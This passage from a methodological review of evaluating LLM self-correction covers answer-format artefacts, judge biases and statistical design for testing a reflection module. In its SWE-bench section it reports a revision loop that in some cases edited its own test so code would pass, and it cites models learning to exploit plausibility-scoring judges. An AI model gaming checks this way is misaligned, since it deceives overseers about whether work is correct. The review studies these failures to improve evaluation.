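Chen and colleagues applied the split to 29 combinations of model and task. Four of these differ from others only in the wording of the review request. The models were Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and Gemma 4 with 12 billion.

Their original prompts asked for an answer in the form "#### <answer>", and models sometimes copied the placeholder instead of filling it in. When asked to review their work, models also redid the whole solution and often hit the token limit. Many revised answers were therefore unreadable, which made revision look harmful. The researchers then replaced the placeholder with a worked example, asked for a short review and raised the limits. After these changes, most of the remaining unreadable answers were first answers, which made revision look helpful.

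The table shows results, in percentage points, for five of the eight combinations run with both sets of prompts. The format part of the net gain combines recovery and loss, and the rest is content.

| Qwen3.5 model and task | Net gain, original prompts | Format part | Net gain, new prompts | Format part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GSM8K | −6.8 | −6.5 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| 2B, MMLU | −5.3 | −5.7 | +8.0 | +10.3 |
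| 0.8B, GSM8K | −9.0 | −10.3 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.8B, ARC | +0.7 | −3.7 | −4.0 | +0.7 |
| 2B, GSM8K | −21.3 | −12.3 | −1.7 | +0.7 |

The net gain changed sign in four of the eight combinations. In the first three rows, a loss became a gain, and most or all of the change was in the format part.

The other two rows fit this explanation less well. On ARC, the format part rose while the net gain fell, so the content part must have fallen by about 9 points. With the 2-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the content part was −9.0 points under the original prompts. The new prompts may have changed the reasoning as well as the format. Another scoring fault could also explain the ARC result, because the original program sometimes took a stray letter from unfinished reasoning as the answer.

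With the new prompts, the 9-billion-parameter model had the largest gain, 14.5 points on MMLU, and 13.8 of those points came from format recovery. Gemma gained 0.5 to 4.0 points on three tasks without changing any readable answers. On trivia questions, however, 3.0 points of the 4-billion-parameter model's 3.3-point gain came from changes in content. The two smallest models changed many readable answers, but mostly for the worse.

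Chen and colleagues also tried a published prompt that tells the model to keep its answer if it is confident and to put the final answer between two "##" marks. Qwen models also use these marks for headings, which caused the scoring program to misread answers. The 9-billion-parameter model seemed to lose 1.3 points over the whole procedure, although the change due to the content of its answers was a gain of 0.5 points.

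### Forcing a readable answer

To test the format explanation more directly, Chen and colleagues kept the text of both responses and extracted the answers again. For multiple-choice questions, they added "Final answer (a single letter):" to each response and allowed the model to generate only an option letter. This technique, called constrained decoding, makes every answer readable. If format produced the gain, the net gain should then move towards the content part.

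The table shows the six combinations in which at least 8 percent of first answers were originally unreadable. TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions. The last column shows the fraction by which constrained decoding reduced the gap between the original net gain and the content part.

| Qwen3.5 model and task | Original net gain | Content part | Net gain, constrained | Gap closed |
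|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, MMLU | +2.0 | −2.3 | −1.7 | 85% |
| 2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | −0.3 | 81% |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | +3.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 75% |
| 9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.8 | +5.3 | 67% |
| 4B, CommonSenseQA | +7.0 | 0.0 | +2.5 | 64% |
| 4B, MMLU | +10.5 | 0.0 | +4.8 | 55% |

The median is 71 percent. (The paper's text refers to eight combinations, but only these six meet its condition.) Format therefore explains most of the apparent gain, though about 5 points remain on MMLU for the two larger models. Some of the unreadable first answers may have been wrong, in which case the repairs were real. The added line is also a new request, so it may do more than reveal an answer the model already had. For example, if the first response stopped mid-calculation, the model has to guess a letter from unfinished work.

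An earlier experiment appended the words "Therefore, my final answer is" to the model's first response and let it continue for 32 tokens. With the 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, this recovered the right answer for 63.5 percent of the unreadable responses, while a full review recovered 19.2 percent. On MMLU, the review recovered 56 percent and the continuation 41 percent. The review may have improved some of those MMLU answers as well as their format.

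### Much larger models

Chen and colleagues also tested two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, in five combinations. Revision raised accuracy by 8.0 to 27.5 points, but the content part was zero in all five. In three, no readable answer changed, and in the other two, revision corrected as many answers as it spoiled.

This is weak evidence that large models don't correct themselves. Across the five combinations, between 22 and 49 percent of first answers were unreadable, and four exceeded the study's limit of 25 percent. The largest gain came from Hy3 on MMLU, where data collection stopped early, leaving about 78 questions with two readable answers. With no changes found among 78 questions, the true rate of change could still be nearly 4 percent.

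The content part also excludes every question with an unreadable answer, and whether the revised answer is readable depends on the revision itself. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this selection on an outcome. The exclusion could hide real corrections, because responses probably run out of tokens more often on hard questions, where a first answer is more likely to need correcting. Chen and colleagues also set the 25 percent limit after seeing early results and did not formally preregister the study.

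### Judges that reward the look of a revision

Essays and other open-ended answers need a judge, often another language model. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines refinement-aware bias as a change in a judge's score when the judge is told that an answer is a revision. In its example, the original answer gets 6 points and the revised answer gets 7, or 8 if the judge is also shown the original. The extra point can't reflect quality, because the revised text is the same in both cases.

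In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) took otherwise unchanged answers and added a sentence saying that the response had been carefully revised. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, this raised average scores by 0.41 to 1.15 points out of 10, depending on the benchmark. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, flattering additions barely changed scores on average, but the published average combines five kinds of addition, so it doesn't show the effect of claiming a revision.

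Judges can also give a text a lower score when they are told it is a revision of one that scored poorly. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) labelled unchanged texts as revisions and added an attempt number and a randomly chosen low score from a supposed earlier review. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores than they did without this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell the most, by 0.71 points on a five-point scale. In a system that revises an answer until a judge accepts it, showing the judge the earlier score could therefore hide a real improvement.

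Language-model judges no longer reliably favour longer answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) asked judges to compare two answers after padding one with extra words. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the padding, but all five 2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, penalised it. Wordiness might therefore have raised a revision's score in 2023 but might lower it now. The study did not test whether the newer judges favour answers labelled as revisions.

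Revision may also make a wrong answer more convincing. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) argues that a judge without a reference answer measures plausibility instead of correctness, and that a model trained against such a judge learns to exploit this. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted wrong answers 1.2 percent of the time, down from 71.9 percent.

### Tests that serve as both feedback and score

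When a model revises its program until it passes a test, passing is poor evidence that the program is right. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference between passing and correctness, using 449 bug reports from Python projects. The reports came without tests, so a model wrote one for each bug, and a revision loop used that test as feedback for up to 15 rounds. Hidden tests written by the projects' developers determined the score.

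With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first version of the code failed the model-written test in 220 cases. After revision, 22 of these passed, but in 4 of the 22 the loop had changed the test itself. Of the 22, 14 failed the hidden tests and 1 had already passed them before revision, so the loop fixed 7 programs. It also broke 2 others that had been correct. The net gain was therefore 5 programs, compared with 22 when scored by the model-written tests.

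According to one bug report, the web framework Django displayed data as {'foo': 'bar'} instead of {"foo": "bar"}. The revised code handled this example, which the visible test also used. But when it could not convert data to the required format, it displayed the placeholder for an empty value. The hidden test checked that such data appeared as ordinary text.

Even when the model was shown the developers' tests, 13 of the 223 programs that passed them failed older tests of features that should have kept working. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) concludes that a test used during repair can't later count as unseen validation. İşcan avoided this problem by using hidden tests.

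The same fault can affect essay scoring. In the guided condition of Lee and colleagues' RefineBench, the checklist provides both the feedback and the score. When they show the model only some of the items, the withheld items can serve the same purpose as hidden tests.

### Checking the score

Unreadable answers are the easiest scoring fault to detect. A study can report the share of unreadable answers before and after revision and, if the shares differ, report separately how much of the gain came from content and how much from format. Dropping the unreadable answers is a poor alternative because it also drops their questions, which may be harder than the rest.

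Researchers who store every response can extract the answers again without generating new text. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a program that searched a judge's verdicts for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the program counted every wrong answer as right. The researchers noticed the error because a model with 1.5 billion parameters seemed to score 100 percent on trivia questions, and they fixed the scores by regrading the stored text. If some answers still can't be extracted, constrained decoding can show how much of the gain depends on format.

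Reading a sample of responses by hand catches errors that the extraction failure rate misses, such as when the program extracts the wrong number. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) checked 500 responses and found that the program extracted an answer from 98.7 percent, with false positives in 0.9 percent. *LogicSkills* (2026) checked 100 extractions and found one clear error, in which the model changed its answer partway through the response and the extractor missed the change. A study of self-correction should therefore oversample responses in which the answer changes.

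The final score should be based on evidence that was not used in the revision. For code, this means hidden tests, including tests of features that worked before the revision. For essays, it means checklist items that the model was not shown, and a judge that reads the original and the revision without labels showing which is which, earlier scores or claims of improvement.

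## How would one test an added self-correction component from start to finish?

An invented example, with invented figures, shows how the controls described so far fit into one experiment. A team has a coding agent that fixes reported bugs in Python projects. The agent edits the code, runs the visible tests and submits its work, which is scored as solved or unsolved by hidden tests. The team then adds a reflection module: when the visible tests fail, the model writes a paragraph about what went wrong, and the agent tries again with that paragraph in its context.

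The module's results on 400 development tasks looked good, and the team now has to decide what would count as proof that it works.

### The claim and what would refute it

The team claims that the content of the reflections raises the share of tasks solved, and that reflection raises it by more than fresh attempts using the same compute. Claiming only that the module helps would be too vague to test, because the module adds compute, text and another attempt all at once. The team sets 2 percentage points as the smallest gain worth having.

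Testing this claim requires comparing real reflection with a placebo and with fresh attempts. For each comparison, the team calculates a 95 percent interval for the difference. If either interval lies entirely below 2 points, the result refutes the claim. If neither does and both lie entirely above zero, the result supports it. Any other result leaves the question open, which is what usually happens in a small study.

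### Six arms from one first attempt

All the arms share the agent's first attempt at each task. If that attempt passes the visible tests, every arm submits the same code. If it fails, the team saves the agent's state and continues from it in six ways. Each arm except the first can spend up to $1 more, and submits the first version that passes the visible tests, or its last version if none does.

| Arm | What happens after the first failure |
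|---|---|
| Agent alone | The agent submits its first attempt. |
| Fresh attempts | The agent starts again from the original code without seeing its first attempt. |
| Generic retry | The agent continues from its failed code with the message "Try again". |
| Placebo reflection | The agent also gets a paragraph of general debugging advice. |
| Real reflection | The agent gets the module's paragraph instead. |
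| Told the error | The agent gets a paragraph by a person who has seen the developers' fix and explains where the attempt went wrong. |

The agent sees the same test output in each of the last four arms. The placebo comes from a model call of the same length as a real reflection and has the same mix of prose, numbers and code. The arms can share a first attempt only if the module has no effect before the first failure. If the agent's instructions mention the module, for example, each arm needs its own first attempt.

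The last arm gives an upper bound, since no real module would have a person who knows the fix. It also serves as a positive control to check the experiment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts an earlier method that used known positive controls, along with a null test that compares two samples from the same model. The team can run a null test by running one arm twice. A large difference between the runs would point to a fault in the experiment.

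### What each pattern of results would support

| Result | Best-supported reading |
|---|---|
| Real reflection beats both the placebo and fresh attempts | The content helps and is worth its cost. |
| Real reflection beats the placebo but not fresh attempts | The content helps, but there is no evidence that it is a better use of the money. |
| Real reflection ties with the placebo, and both beat the generic retry | The extra text or model call helps, whatever its content. |
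| Real reflection, placebo and generic retry tie, and all beat fresh attempts | Continuing from the failed code helps, and reflection adds nothing. |
| All of these arms tie, and all beat the agent alone | Extra attempts explain the gain. |
| The placebo does worse than the generic retry | The placebo does harm, so comparing it with real reflection exaggerates the benefit. |
| Telling the agent the error beats real reflection by a wide margin | A better diagnosis could add much more. |
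| Telling the agent the error is no better than a generic retry | The agent can't use a correct diagnosis, or it can't solve the remaining tasks at all. |

A tie in this table means that the arms have passed an equivalence test.

### Does the module fire?

Reflexion's reflection step never ran with Mirzaei's smallest model, so the team has to count how often its own module runs. Here, the visible tests fail on 40 percent of tasks, and the module runs on all of those.

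*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds medical agents, points out that how often a module fires limits how much it can affect the score. If a module fires on 4 percent of tasks and nothing else differs, switching it off can change the score by at most 4 points. In that study, automatic summarisation fired in only 2 to 5 percent of runs.

A component that rarely fires can also appear to change scores when it didn't. When the researchers switched on a reminder to submit a missing answer file, GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.65 to 0.52. But the reminder led to only four submissions, all wrong, so it hadn't changed any score. The drop came from differences between runs that arose before any reminder appeared. The invented experiment is protected against this because its conditions share the same first attempt.

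If the module rarely fires, the team can test it on tasks where it fires more often. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) tests each mechanism only on the kinds of task that exercise it. The team must select tasks by an event that occurred before the arms diverged, such as the first failed test. It should then scale the result to the full set of tasks, so a 5-point gain on 40 percent of them becomes a 2-point gain overall. The team could also force the module to run, but that would test a different product.

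The team should also read the traces of tasks that only one arm solved. In *Towards Hyper Agents*, the score fell when the researchers removed a verification step, but the lost points did not trace back to a missing check.

### When to use a factorial design

The six arms test one component. If the team also wants to add a memory that stores old reflections, it needs a factorial design to find out whether the effect of one component depends on the other. This design tests the system with neither component, with each one alone, and with both.

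*APT-Agent* (2026) reports such a test for a security-testing agent with one module that corrects failed commands and another that cuts redundant actions. The agent succeeded in 59 of 70 runs with both modules, 50 without the correction module, 46 without the redundancy module and 38 with neither. The modules seem to work almost independently, since the separate drops of 9 and 13 add up to 22 and removing both lowered the count by 21. However, if the four counts are independent samples, the 95 percent interval for the interaction is about 15 runs either way, so the modules could still depend on each other a great deal.

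An interaction combines four noisy scores instead of two, so detecting one takes about twice as many tasks as detecting an equally large difference between two versions. The number of versions also grows quickly. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) needed 22,140 evaluations to test 27 combinations of prompt constraints on 164 problems with five models.

A factorial design is worth the extra runs when the claim is about the combination, or when one component might make the other redundant. If the memory is already in place and the team only wants to decide whether to add reflection, the six arms are enough. Ranking several components by importance is harder still. *YouRA* (2026) removed four components of a research agent, including reflection, one at a time, and compared the resulting drops in performance over 30 combinations of model and task. None of the differences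 between the drops was close to significant.

### Comparing two arms task by task

In the development study, real reflection solved 25 tasks that the placebo did not, and the placebo solved 7 that real reflection did not. The arms had the same result on the other 368. To check whether luck could explain this, McNemar's test treats the 32 discordant pairs as tosses of a fair coin. The two-sided p-value is

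$$p = 2\sum_{k=25}^{32}\binom{32}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{32} = 0.002$$

The factor of 2 allows for an equally lopsided result in favour of the placebo. A one-sided test omits this factor, which is valid only if the team chose the direction before seeing the results.

The size of the gain matters as well. With $b$ and $c$ for the two discordant counts and $n$ for the number of tasks, the difference is $(b-c)/n$, or 4.5 points, and its standard error is

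$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n} = 1.4 \text{ points}$$

The 95 percent interval runs from 1.8 to 7.2 points.

In a small study, even a large difference can be due to chance. In *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026), a code-repair agent solved 18 of 27 tasks with its knowledge base and 13 without it. It solved eight tasks only with the knowledge base and three only without it, which gives a p-value of 0.23. With five or fewer of these discordant pairs, the exact two-sided test can't reach the 5 percent level, even if every pair favours the same condition.

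The team should also choose in advance between the exact significance test and its usual approximation. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes a gap of 0.46 points between two models on 10,042 questions. The approximation gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gives 0.054, so the choice determines whether the gap is significant at the 0.05 level.

### How many tasks does it take?

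For each task, let $D$ be 1 if only real reflection solves it, −1 if only the placebo does, and 0 otherwise. The expected value of $D$ is $\delta$, the true difference in solve rate. If $\psi$ is the share of discordant tasks, meaning those that only one of the two solves, the variance of $D$ is $\psi - \delta^2$, and the standard error of the average over $N$ tasks is $\sqrt{(\psi-\delta^2)/N}$.

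A result is significant at the 5 percent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80 percent of studies to pass that line, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting $\delta$ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $N$ gives

$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\psi-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

In the development study, 8 percent of tasks were discordant, and the team plans for 10 percent to be safe. To detect a 2-point difference, it needs 7.85 × 0.0996 / 0.0004, or about 1,950 tasks. The table gives approximate task counts for other differences, also assuming 10 percent discordant.

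| Tasks | Expected discordant pairs | Difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | None |
| 150 | 15 | 7 points |
| 300 | 30 | 5 points |
| 500 | 50 | 4 points |
| 1,950 | 195 | 2 points |
| 7,850 | 785 | 1 point |

Studies in this field often use 30 to 150 items. *SHarP* (2026) switched off agent modules one at a time on 30 to 50 tasks, with one run per task. *SudoBench* (2026) has 45 scenarios for each comparison and reports what its test can detect at that size, which few studies do. Samples this small can reveal large effects but will usually miss an improvement of 2 or 3 points. A significant result from such a sample will probably overstate the effect, because only a large observed difference can reach significance.

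Running both arms on the same tasks greatly reduces the number of tasks needed. If the arms solved about half the tasks and ran on separate sets, the team would need about 9,800 tasks per arm. On one public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired formula typically required less than half as many questions as an unpaired one. Kotawala also warns that three of five common formulas and tools give half the correct number if the user takes the sample size for one arm and adjusts it for pairing.

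The team can only guess the discordant share before the study starts. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) describes a solution from clinical trials, in which someone counts the discordant pairs partway through without seeing which arm succeeded in each. If 15 percent of the first 300 tasks were discordant, the team would need about 2,900 tasks instead of 1,950.

### Repeated runs are not extra tasks

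A coding agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports running 12 agent setups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. The best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

They estimate that detecting a 2-point gain typically takes about nine runs per agent. This is compatible with the figure of 1,950 tasks because it applies to a narrower question. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on one benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Nine runs can show whether the module helps with those 500 bugs, but not how well the result carries over to other bugs.

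Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates the two sources of uncertainty. Suppose the team has only 500 tasks. Of the variance of 0.10 in $D$, 0.06 comes from luck in individual runs and 0.04 from real differences in how much reflection helps on each task. With $K$ runs per task in each arm, the smallest difference it can reliably detect is

$$2.80\sqrt{\frac{0.04+0.06/K}{500}}$$

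This is 4.0 points with one run, 2.9 with five, and never less than 2.5 however many runs the team does. New tasks reduce both kinds of uncertainty, so adding tasks is usually a better use of the budget than adding runs.

If each task is run several times, the team should average the runs within each task, take the difference between the arms, and calculate the standard error across tasks. Ten runs of 195 tasks give 1,950 pairs of outcomes, but if each task came out the same way every time, they would contain no more information than 195 pairs. Treating them as independent would then make the standard error 3.2 times too small.

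A bootstrap does the same job by repeatedly redrawing whole tasks at random and recording how much the difference varies. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) redrew 304 queries 4,000 times. If many bugs come from the same project, the team should treat each project as one cluster. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that ignoring the clusters made the standard error about three times too small.

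### Correcting for many comparisons

Six arms allow 15 pairwise comparisons. If none of the arms really differed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 54 percent chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level.

The Holm correction deals with this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. No adjusted value may be smaller than the one before it. İşcan planned three comparisons, with one-sided p-values of 0.00014, 0.0011 and 0.0041. Multiplying them by 3, 2 and 1 gives 0.0004, 0.0021 and 0.0041, so all three remain significant. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, applies the correction to every pair of models, not just the pairs a user chooses to report.

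The team's main claim needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it requires both comparisons to succeed. Requiring both also lowers the chance of success. If each has 80 percent power, both will succeed between 60 and 80 percent of the time. The other comparisons still need the correction.

### Claims that the module makes no difference

If the real and placebo arms score almost the same and the team wants to report that content doesn't matter, it can use two one-sided tests. One test is for ruling out a benefit of 2 points or more, and the other is for ruling out a loss that large. Both tests pass at the 5 percent level exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and +2 points.

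With 1,950 tasks and discordant counts of 98 and 97, the interval runs from about −1.1 to +1.2 points, so the arms are equivalent within the margin. With 150 tasks and counts of 8 and 7, it runs from −3.6 to +4.9, and the team can't claim equivalence. If there is no true difference, the team needs about 2,140 tasks for an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence. Showing that a module does nothing useful therefore takes at least as many tasks as showing that it helps.

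### Registering the plan and confirming the result

The 4.5-point gain in the development study is probably an overestimate. The team tried several versions of the module on those tasks and kept the best one, which may have been partly lucky. The team should plan the main study around a 2-point gain and run it on tasks that nobody used during development.

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on the approach and objectives before collecting data. The guidance formally excludes agents but says many of its practices apply to them. It suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the items for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final evaluation. The team has 400 tasks for development and 1,950 for evaluation, roughly the reverse of that split. But NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb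 and says the absolute size of the sets usually matters more.

The registered plan should specify the prompts, the two main comparisons, the 2-point margin, the number of tasks and the treatment of crashed runs. Some rules can go into the analysis code. In *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing fairness, the software reports "insufficient sample" for any group with fewer than 25 pairs, so the researchers can't decide later to test that group anyway.

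İşcan's preregistration also specified how to word a negative result. The study had an estimated 72 percent chance of confirming one of its main effects, and a much lower chance if the true effect was half as large. İşcan therefore decided that a non-significant result in the predicted direction would count as "failed to confirm", not "refuted".

İşcan retested effects from an earlier experiment with new outputs on the same tasks. This guards against lucky outputs, but only new tasks can test whether the effects came from an unusual set of tasks.

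### What to publish

Readers need the result of every arm on every task, because totals alone don't show how many pairs were discordant. They also need the number of times the module fired, the cost of each arm, and the share of outputs that the scoring program could not read. NAAIMES recommends keeping full logs with the model version, provider, code version, prompts and settings. Mirzaei released the text of every response so that others can regrade the answers.

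For agents, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) provides a three-part checklist covering whether success at the task requires the ability in question, whether the score correctly identifies success, and what the benchmark reports. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) shows how to fill it in. Its researchers kept the test data hidden from the agent, had a separate agent do the scoring, and named the lack of a human baseline as their main gap.

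### The full design and a minimal one

Suppose a first attempt costs 50 cents. The full design needs 1,950 first attempts (975 dollars), then up to 1 dollar per task for each of five arms on the 780 tasks where the visible tests fail (3,900 dollars). The total is at most 4,875 dollars, half the cost of giving every arm its own first attempt. The arm in which the model is told the error also needs 780 handwritten explanations. At ten minutes each, these take 130 hours, so the team may prefer to run this arm on a random sample of 100 failures.

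Finding enough tasks may be harder than paying for them, since 1,950 is nearly four times the size of SWE-bench Verified.

A minimal version keeps the fresh attempts, the placebo and the real reflection, and uses the first attempts as the results for the agent alone, at no extra cost. With 300 tasks, it costs at most 510 dollars and can usually detect a difference of 5 points. This is enough to decide whether the module is worth more work, but a null result would not show that the module is useless. NAAIMES leaves open which practices evaluators with little money should prioritize. For a claim about self-correction, the placebo and the fresh attempts should be the last things to cut, because without them evaluators can't tell where a gain came from, even with a very large sample.
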